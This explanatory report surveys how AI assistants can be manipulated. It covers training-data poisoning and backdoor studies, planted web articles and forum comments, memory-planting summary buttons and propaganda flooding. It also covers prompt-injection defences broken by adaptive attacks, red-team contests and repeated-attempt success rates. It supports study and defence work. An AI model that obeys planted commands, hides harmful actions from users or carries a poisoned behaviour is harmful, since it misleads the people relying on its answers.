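In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues published the best-known experiment on this risk in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger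 phrase and behave normally otherwise.

A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. The largest model would then have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest, because it trained on more than 20 times as much text.

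This doesn't show that 250 web pages could make ChatGPT recommend Filter C. Anthropic describes the planted behaviour as simple and low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the behaviour would survive post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also put the documents into the training data themselves, while a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's selection and filters.

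Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a harmful behaviour planted in the initial training data survived clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, most strongly when 0.1% of that data was poisoned. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) qualifies the idea that only the number of poisoned documents matters. In its fine-tuning experiments, adding enough clean examples weakened a behaviour planted with 500 poisoned examples, but not one planted with 1,500.

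The closest match to the water filter is an experiment on brand preferences. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could reach training data through the comment sections of other people's websites. They simulated this on stored web pages and estimated the chance that a planted comment would end up in the data:

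3.4% (pages with comments) × 71.9% (comment survives text extraction) × 5.5% (page passes the filters) ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which is a lot for a person but feasible for a program.

Graf and colleagues then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models' preferences shifted towards that company. Post-training on clean data removed much of the shift, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. If that trend continues, slanted comments may have little effect on the much larger models that people use, but nobody has shown that the trend does continue.

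Training is therefore a slower and less certain route for an attacker than retrieval, but the damage is harder to repair. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* points out that citations and sources vanish once false information becomes training data, so a user who doubts an answer has no page to check. An operator can delete a false article from a document store the same day they find it, but Graf and colleagues warn that undoing poisoned training may mean retraining the model from scratch.

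## The view that this is web spam in a new form

Search engines attract the same manipulators as AI assistants, and they have never verified most of what they list. For decades, website owners have tried to push weak pages up the results with purchased links, copied text and hidden keywords. Search companies never eliminated this spam, but they kept enough of it off the first page for search to stay useful. On this view, AI search can do the same with good ranking, penalties and constant policing. These methods are in the lowest grade of novelty because they change which pages the model receives but not the model itself.

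The main strength of the argument is that an attacker still has to get past the search engine. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) explains that a page on the open web has to rank highly in search results before the model can use it. Search engine optimization (SEO), the work of helping pages rank, is an industry worth more than $80 billion a year, which suggests that a high position is hard to get.

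Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the newer practice of writing or placing web content so that AI assistants cite or recommend it. Authoritative language, quotations and statistics can affect whether a model cites a page. Honest site owners can use these techniques too, so a search company can't simply ban GEO.

Sissons, who works for an SEO agency, writes in *Negative GEO experiment* that it is unclear whether language models resist manipulation as well as search engines do. Several tests and investigations now give a partial answer.

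### One invented article

In 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article on his own website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and put himself first. The article used no hidden command, but within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating his claims as fact, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

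This shows that the attack can work on live systems, but not how often. Germain chose a subject with no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data shows a flat line for searches on that subject.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to fool an assistant with her own article, which named her the winner of a later contest, but the assistant still named Germain. He thinks his claim carried more weight in search by then because several blog posts and his own BBC article had repeated it. The BBC article said the claim was false, so debunking it may have helped it rank. In this case, ranking kept out a false page only in favour of an older false one.

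Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. He had also invented some traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When his Scientific American interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview, the summary at the top of its search results, described them as real.

In a more dangerous test, researchers at Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems, put a fabricated medical claim on a normal-looking website and applied ordinary optimization techniques. According to CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026), an interview with Lasso's Eliya Saban, the claim reached AI answers with a success rate of 98% in some cases. That figure is the best result, not an average, and Lasso has a commercial interest in the problem.

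Ahrefs, which makes SEO software, created a website for a fictional business and planted conflicting articles about it elsewhere. False but detailed stories spread further in AI answers than the facts on the business's own site. Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* argues that Ahrefs misinterpreted its results. An invented business is also an unusually easy target, because no customer or journalist has written about it.

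### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker can add text to a page that already ranks in search results, which avoids the work of getting a new page to rank. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Deep-research agents break a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants in Austin, to three open agents that used Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

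Between 17% and 23% of the pages these agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where the public writes the content. The agents also retrieved the same pages for different questions. One agent retrieved a single YouTube video for 11 different questions about household products. An attacker therefore only needs to find a page that comes up for many questions on a topic, and doesn't have to predict a user's exact question.

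The researchers chose the most frequently retrieved public page for each topic and added about 13 words promoting something that doesn't exist. They made the change inside their own software, between the search engine and the agent, so nothing false went onto the web. An attack succeeds overall with probability

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure),

where exposure means that the agent receives the added text, and a mention means that the report names the invented product or place.

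| Agent | Pages retrieved per question | Exposure | Mention, if exposed | Mention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 28.4 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cite the attacker's content, but in the results those figures are the share of exposed runs that mention the invented name. The last column is a better measure of how often the whole attack worked.

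Even that column favours the attacker in two ways. The researchers picked their target pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider can only approximate. They also added the words to the short extract that a search engine shows under each result, but Google might have taken its extract from another part of the page. They avoided this second problem in another test by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, with about 130 words added at the end of up to three of them. The added text was at most 4% of what the agents received, yet 18% to 31% of all reports mentioned the invented name.

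Zhang and colleagues didn't test how long such comments would survive moderation. After they released a draft, moderators of a Reddit forum about medical supplements recognised that manipulators were already targeting the forum and changed its rules. The researchers then asked Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from such forums, with a planted recommendation for a nonexistent compound. The agent received the text in 99 cases and recommended the compound in 46, or 10% of all the questions.

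The researchers couldn't attack commercial agents without publishing false text, so they counted citations instead. Public-content sites supplied 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (three of 748) in OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may have read more such pages than it cited, but the gap still suggests that a developer has a good deal of control over its agent's exposure to these sites, as the spam comparison predicts.

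### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026) found a promotional method that bypasses search. Some websites have a button for summarising the page with AI. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, which also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company in unrelated conversations weeks later.

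Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found at least 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses. They worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Promoters of free software for adding such buttons call it an "SEO growth hack".

Microsoft counted attempts to plant memories in assistants, but not how many succeeded. It says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. The figures therefore show how willing ordinary companies are to manipulate assistants, but not how many assistants now hold a planted memory.

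Microsoft compares the method with manipulated search rankings and with adware, unwanted software that stays on a computer and displays ads. Adware seems the closer match. Google can demote a bad page in its results for everyone at once, but that wouldn't delete a sentence from a user's saved memories. Labels on retrieved text don't help much either, because the request arrives as the user's own message.

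### The dispute over the Pravda network

The largest test of whether sheer volume can steer AI answers is the Pravda network, a group of propaganda websites that mass-translate material from pro-Kremlin sources. One of its sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to figures cited by The Decoder, so human readers may not be the main audience.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported an audit in which NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the network. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. According to the AI Incident Database's 2025 copy of the fuller report, the audit covered 450 responses, of which 48% debunked the claim and 18% gave no answer on it. NewsGuard also reported that the network published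 3.6 million articles in 2024 and said that Western AI systems had incorporated them in their outputs. The number of articles shows the size of the effort, but not how many of them any chatbot used.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions four times each from both Manchester and Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four answers cited them to support a false claim.

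The kind of question made a large difference:

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| 5 from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 on details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a "data void", a subject on which reputable sources have published little, so chatbots use whatever they can find. They see little evidence of "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web to influence language models. That term comes from researchers who argue the opposing case in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

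They also say that NewsGuard didn't publish all of its audit prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and that it used obscure prompts meant to get past safety filters. They add that it confused answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard had a separate category for debunking, so any confusion would be in how it classified particular answers, which outsiders can't check without the rules.

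The Harvard-published study has weaknesses too. Its 416 answers come from only 13 questions, so they are less informative than answers to 416 separate questions would be. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, and the researchers collected the answers on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after that report was published, so developers had time to correct their chatbots' answers to those five. A later check from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), also found chatbots dismissing two of the false stories from NewsGuard's report, but its author calls the test anecdotal.

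The two percentages are compatible because the audits used different chatbots, claims and styles of question. NewsGuard's 33% is closer to what a determined questioner can get out of a chatbot. The 5% probably overstates what most people encounter, since every question in that study was about a known falsehood.

A campaign can exploit a data void without having created it. Lawfare attributes some failures to stories that spread widely enough to surface in searches, and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could target a void on purpose, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes everything and doesn't concentrate on neglected subjects. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids even if nobody plans it.

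The remedy depends on the cause. More good journalism on neglected subjects would help if the problem is voids, but if it is flooding, search companies should penalise the sites. Penalties may come too late once other sites have picked up the material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia's references and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts. An assistant that never reads a Pravda site could still pick up its claims from Wikipedia.

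### Why obscure questions are easiest to steer

Like comparing sources, ranking offers little protection when few honest pages discuss the question. With so few competing pages, the false article about Filter C will probably reach the top ten however weak its reputation is.

Germain advises people to trust AI answers more on common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, and less on product recommendations, local businesses and news.

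In the Cornell tests, planted comments rarely or never reached the agents on two supplement topics, because few public pages came up repeatedly. They reached the agents far more often on popular practical subjects where people rely on forums, such as dating apps and how to cancel an internet contract. Planting comments therefore works better on questions that forum users discuss all the time, unlike setting up a new website, which works better on questions that nobody has answered.

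Plausibility also mattered. When STORM received the planted text, it always recommended an invented roadside assistance service but never recommended an invented cryptocurrency investment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model is more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

### What Google can police

Until 2026, Google's spam policy defined spam as content designed to deceive users or manipulate its systems "in order to rank highly". The current policy also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in Google's search engine. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

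On 15 May 2026, Google made clear that its existing spam policies cover AI answers. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the change introduced no new rules. It still matters to companies that sell GEO services. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* explains that Google can now treat spam tactics as violations when their aim is to get a brand into an AI answer.

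Google's rules fit some attacks better than others. Google lists white text on a white background as an example of forbidden hidden text, so the seller's page for Filter B breaks a rule that a program can check. Google also forbids mass-producing pages by copying and translating other people's content, which resembles what the Pravda network does.

The false article about Filter C is harder to catch because it is a single original page with no hidden text or purchased links. Google could still act against it as an attempt to manipulate AI answers, but it would first have to find out that the laboratory tests never took place.

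Defenses against web spam also have a gap for planted comments. Google counts forum comments as spam if they contain links meant to raise a site's ranking, but the Cornell comments only needed to name a product. Google also generally assumes that a page matches the quality of the rest of its site, so a new thread on a respected forum starts with an advantage. In practice, the forum's moderators, many of whom are volunteers, are responsible for removing such comments.

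Google completed a spam update in June 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*. The update shows that Google is still enforcing its spam rules, but not whether AI answers improved. Measuring an effect would require asking the same questions before and after such a change and counting the manipulated answers. Lasso's result appeared in June, a month after the policy change, but the company may have run its tests earlier.

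Governments can also police manipulators. The US and Britain have banned fake reviews, as CUHK Business School notes, but content written for AI systems may not address consumers at all. Germain sees legal liability as another source of pressure. Section 230, an American law, protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, but he thinks it may not cover answers that a company's own AI composes, a question courts would have to settle.

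### Spam filters for AI answers

The makers of assistants can also add their own filters after the search engine ranks the results. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) has the model sort its search results into three groups before it writes. The model may use the first group as evidence and the second only if necessary, and it must ignore the third. It sorts the results using a library of lessons from earlier cases, much as a spam filter improves with experience.

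Early results for such methods are mixed. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) tested defences on 247 questions with three models, using ordinary-looking pages optimized to spread misinformation. Existing safeguards were largely ineffective, but a simple method designed to counter these attacks made them substantially less successful and did little harm to normal answers. *SafeGEO* (2026) studied shopping recommendations when sellers rewrite their own pages. This made assistants considerably more likely to recommend flawed products, and simple defences only partly prevented the effect.

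Zhang and colleagues found that one standard filter would have discarded genuine forum comments more often than planted recommendations. The filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, because some older attacks contained strings of gibberish, but the planted recommendations were more fluent than the real posts. Comparing finished reports didn't help either, because a poisoned report closely resembled the clean report on the same question.

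Blocking public-content sites stops this attack. With Co-STORM, it lowered the average quality score of reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues think users would still lose something, because the score takes little account of personal experience, which is often why people consult a forum. They also estimated that having a language model screen every retrieved page would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, or by 7% to 11% if it screened only public content. They gave no detection rates for such screening, so a good screening model might still work.

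### One answer in place of ten results

A search engine shows its user several results with their addresses. Someone who finds Germain's article that way can see that a journalist has ranked himself first on his own website, and can look at the next result. An assistant may instead state the article's claim as fact. In one of the Cornell examples, a report relied on an anonymous Reddit user's comment to call an invented Austin restaurant "highly recommended". The citation led to Reddit, but a reader would have had to follow it to learn that the recommendation came from an anonymous comment.

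Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, cited a company's own list that ranked the company first. He also says that since AI Overviews appeared, the traffic Google sends to other sites has fallen by as much as 70% for some kinds of search. This fall doesn't measure what share of readers check a source, but it still counts against the spam comparison, because search engines have always relied on users to reject some of the bad results. Lily Ray, an SEO specialist quoted by Futurism, considers chatbots much easier to trick than Google was two or three years ago.

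Defenders of AI search could cite wide reading as a safeguard, but it didn't protect STORM in the Cornell tests, even though no genuine page mentioned the invented restaurant. STORM reads 28 pages on average, more than most people would open to choose a restaurant, and it mentioned the invented names most often overall. The agents that read more pages were also more likely to receive the planted text, but the three agents differ in other ways, so the number of pages may not be the cause. A rule like RobustRAG's, which drops names that only one source mentions, would have excluded the invented restaurant, but it would also exclude many real restaurants that have just opened.

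## Do defences hold against attackers who adapt?

When Google changes its ranking rules, spammers study the results and rewrite their pages until they rank again. People who hide commands in web pages can likewise test a page on an assistant and change the wording each time it fails. If repeated attempts defeat the defences, the low attack success rates in developers' reports are much weaker evidence of security, and David C and others who call the flaw permanent have the better case.

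### Fixed and adaptive tests

The easiest way to test a defence is to replay a collection of known attacks against it. But people wrote those attacks before the defence existed, often for other models, and its developers may have trained it on similar ones. A filter that had memorised the collection would get a perfect score but miss a new attack written to evade it, a weakness that an adaptive test would expose.

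Image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, are a precedent. Small changes to a picture can fool them. Researchers published many defences against such changes, but others regularly broke these defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Training gave real protection only when it included an ongoing search for new attacks, and then only against the kind of attack in the search.

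### Twelve defences tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published language model defences against adaptive attacks. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop users from extracting forbidden content. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

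Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the SecAlign method, let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. An automated search that revised its attacks after each failure succeeded against the same model 96% of the time. Shilov and colleagues later had similar success against SecAlign, so the result doesn't depend on one team.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against two commercial models with some of the other defences. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are classifiers, and MELON runs the model twice and compares its actions.

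| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

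The fixed attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence. A developer who tested only with them would have concluded the model was safe, but the adaptive search broke it in three-quarters of cases. PIGuard protected Gemini best, but with it Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Between them, participants broke all 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search broke 69% with up to 800 attempts at each. (An appendix lists a success rate of 0.0% for GPT-5 in one travel scenario. Either the rate was rounded down to zero or that scenario wasn't among the 29.) The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, while the search ran only once. Three people each attempted all 29 scenarios.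 The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

None of this is evidence against CaMeL and similar designs, which Nasr and colleagues left out because most of the attacks would have failed against them automatically.

### What defenders can say in reply

One objection is that the attackers had more computation and feedback than a real attacker would. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computation because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. When they attacked a classifier, they could also see how confident it was that the text was malicious, which an outsider normally can't.

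Feedback probably mattered more than the amount of computation. Where the search succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. Anyone can open an account with a public assistant and try a hundred versions of a page, but an outsider usually can't see the answers of a company's internal assistant, which makes this kind of search harder.

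Several of the tested defences came from industry, including Google's Model Armor and Meta's PromptGuard classifier, though defenders can also say that most were academic. Most of the results are for one defence at a time, whereas a leading developer combines several layers. When Nasr and colleagues put PIGuard in front of Meta SecAlign, the attack success rate fell from 96% to 64%. That is a real improvement, but attacks were still far from rare, and the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

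The trained defences in the study had also learned from attacks prepared in advance or found by weak methods. OpenAI's GPT-Red looks for new attacks while the defending model trains, which is closer to what worked for image classifiers. The 2025 results therefore don't show how well GPT-5.6 or its successors resist adaptive attackers.

That leads to the most important reply, that newer models do far better. Developers' own tests support it, but independent tests are more convincing.

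### Public contests

The UK's AI Security Institute describes a contest in which participants sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 AI agents. Just over 60,000 of the attacks worked, or about 3%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the same contest, reports success rates near 100% when attackers can try repeatedly. Nearly every agent broke most of its rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

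*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second contest, which covered only indirect prompt injection. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

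These rates don't describe ordinary use. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers had also asked for the companies' filters to be turned off, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning.

Some models have since become much more resistant. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, uses attacks from such contests on new models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, at least one of 15 attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic's models did nearly as well. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts the failure rate of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. All of these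 models are recent, so general progress evidently doesn't make models resistant automatically.

Gray Swan is only partly independent of the developers. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a conflict-of-interest policy. But it also sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*.

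A more basic problem with the tracker's low rates is that its attacks no longer adapt. Contest participants adjust their attacks to the models in front of them, but the tracker replays a fixed collection of those attacks against later models. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. However, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, so developers may have trained on attacks very similar to the test items.

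### A stronger attacker against the same model

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published an adaptive test of Gemini 4 Argon, the model with the lowest rate that iAfrica reports from the tracker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 AI agents that could compare results and share notes attacked the model together in each of 100 scenarios. They succeeded in 13% of the scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320.

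The strength of the attacker made a large difference:

| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
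| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 99% | 99% |

These results give both sides some support. In each of the first three columns, Google's newer models resist the same attacker much better than its older ones, which fits the developers' view. But Gemini 4 Argon has a perfect record only against weaker attackers, not against one as capable as itself. If attackers can use each new model as soon as developers release it, some of the gain from better training may not last.

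Kurakin and colleagues measured the 34% with the protections outside the model switched off, so it is not an estimate of what happens to Google's customers. They also ran the attacking models without safety classifiers, an advantage that outsiders may not have. In a smaller test with Google's other protections on, a weaker attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

The planted commands also asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure in a conversation about tutoring. The researchers chose these actions to test whether a model ignores commands because they appear in documents, rather than because it recognises them as dangerous. This makes the test more relevant than most to the water filter.

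Kurakin and colleagues say that human attackers have almost run out of ways to attack the best models. They base this on attacks replayed from a contest, which succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This shows that the old attacks rarely work on these models, but people who could study Gemini 4 Argon directly might still find new ones.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

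An attacker who fails once can usually try again. The rates for Opus 4.5 in The Decoder were 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 38% and 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The gap is small after ten attempts and very large after a hundred. The likeliest reason is that the test cases differ in difficulty. Suppose that the model is vulnerable in 63% of them, where each attempt has a 7.5% chance, and that it never fails in the rest. Then the success rates are:

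- one attempt: 0.63 × 7.5% ≈ 4.7%;
- ten attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰) ≈ 34%;
- a hundred attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰⁰) ≈ 63%.

This fits all three figures closely. The real pattern is surely less tidy, and other mixtures of easy and hard cases would fit too, but the figures are hard to explain without some concentration of failures. The contest results also suggest this. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios. They broke 13, though the comparison is rough because they didn't divide their attempts evenly.

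Newer Claude models show a smaller gap. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates for Opus 4.8 of 0.5% with one attempt and 5.5% within 15. If the attempts were independent, the rate within 15 would be about 7.2%. For Opus 5, the quoted rates are 0.2% and 2.0%, and independent attempts would give about 3.0% within 15.

Some kinds of attack can also succeed much more often than others. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports tests on models that write compliance documents. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7% of the time on average, but only 0% to 5% in four categories of attack, so the rate in at least one other category must have been well above the average.

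Because the failures are concentrated, developers could remove most of them by fixing a few weak areas. Concentration also means that the average failure rate may describe hardly any real assistant. In the simple model above, an assistant whose work resembles the vulnerable cases will almost certainly fail within a hundred attempts, while one whose work resembles the other cases never will. In practice, the second assistant could still fail against other attacks, because those cases resisted only the attacks in that collection.

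Attackers who learn can succeed more often than the formula predicts, and the agents in the Google DeepMind test apparently did. At the rate of their first 150 attempts, they would have broken Gemini 4 Argon in about 26% of scenarios by attempt 320, but they reached 34%. The test had only 100 scenarios, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

Cisco found that attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker could continue over several messages and respond to each refusal. The success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. An attacker who works through a web page can't reply to a refusal in the conversation, but can rewrite the page.

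### One page and millions of readers

An attacker may make repeated attempts by writing many pages, or write one page that an assistant reads for many people.

If a page with a hidden command reached a million users of the same assistant, the 0.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 in the contest would mean 5,000 manipulated answers. This estimate treats the page as an average attempt, but a sensible attacker would test pages privately and publish only one that worked, so the real number could be higher. At a 0.5% success rate, finding such a page takes about 200 attempts on average, which a program can easily make.

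The important rate is then how often a page that has worked once works again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. At 50%, the page would manipulate 500,000 of a million answers instead of 5,000.

That figure is probably too high for a real web page. The reruns used the same conversation, whereas a million users would phrase their questions differently and the assistant would retrieve the page alongside different ones each time. The page also has to rank well enough to be retrieved. A developer who discovers the attack can block it for all users at once, but discovery could take much longer for half a million recommendations of Filter B than for as many unauthorised payments, which someone would probably notice very quickly.

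The same page may also work on other companies' assistants. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models in the contest, while attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. An attacker who defeats the most resistant assistant may therefore be able to defeat many of the others without further work.

### What evidence would settle the matter

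A test can fail to break a defence, but as Nasr and colleagues note, that doesn't prove the defence is robust. Likewise, a successful attack on one model doesn't prove that the next will be vulnerable. Better tests could still make one view much more plausible than the other.

The most useful test would cover complete assistants as customers use them, with every filter on. The attackers would be outsiders who know how the defences work, can use the most capable AI models available and earn money when they succeed. They would repeat the test on each new generation of assistants and report how many scenarios they broke, after how many attempts and at what cost.

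The case for training and filtering would be strong if the cost of a first working attack rose steeply with each generation of models, even for attackers with the newest models. If attackers kept finding new attacks for about the same modest sum, that would strongly suggest that the weakness lies in the models' design.

Researchers already measure the cost of attacks in a related problem, where users try to get dangerous information out of a model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding an attack that works on most harmful requests in a subject area costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost of attacking them is above $14,200. But FAR.AI combined techniques that were already public, and it describes its standard as a minimum.

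Prompt injection contests are becoming more realistic. Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform for AI agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty for indirect prompt injections against agents as companies deploy them.

Independent researchers will find it harder to repeat the automated tests. Kurakin and colleagues note that almost nobody releases the code or models behind adaptive attacks, because criminals could use them too. The one open tool they could run broke only 2 of 80 scenarios, so it is too weak for us to learn much from testing a defence against it. Government institutes could help by keeping strong attacking systems private and running them on each new model. They would also need to count a manipulated recommendation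 as a successful attack.

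## Does blocking commands keep the answer true?

A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would not obey the seller's hidden line about Filter B, but it could still be misled by the false article about Filter C, which contains no command. How much this matters depends on how well models can judge what they read.

### The deference argument

Retrieval is useful only if a document can change the model's answer. If a new page reports that Filter A has lost its certification, a model that relies only on its training data will miss the change. Developers therefore want models to defer to documents, at least on some questions. An attacker can exploit this deference by planting a claim. If a competitor invented the report about Filter A, a model that accepts the report is still behaving as its developer intended.

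Training can't fully protect an assistant from false pages. Suppose a false page reads exactly as a true one would, and the assistant has no other information. If it accepts such pages with probability p, it is wrong with probability p when the page is false and 1 − p when the page is true. These error rates add up to 1, so training can lower one only by raising the other. To lower both, the assistant needs something that differs between the two cases, such as other pages, the publisher's identity or relevant background knowledge.

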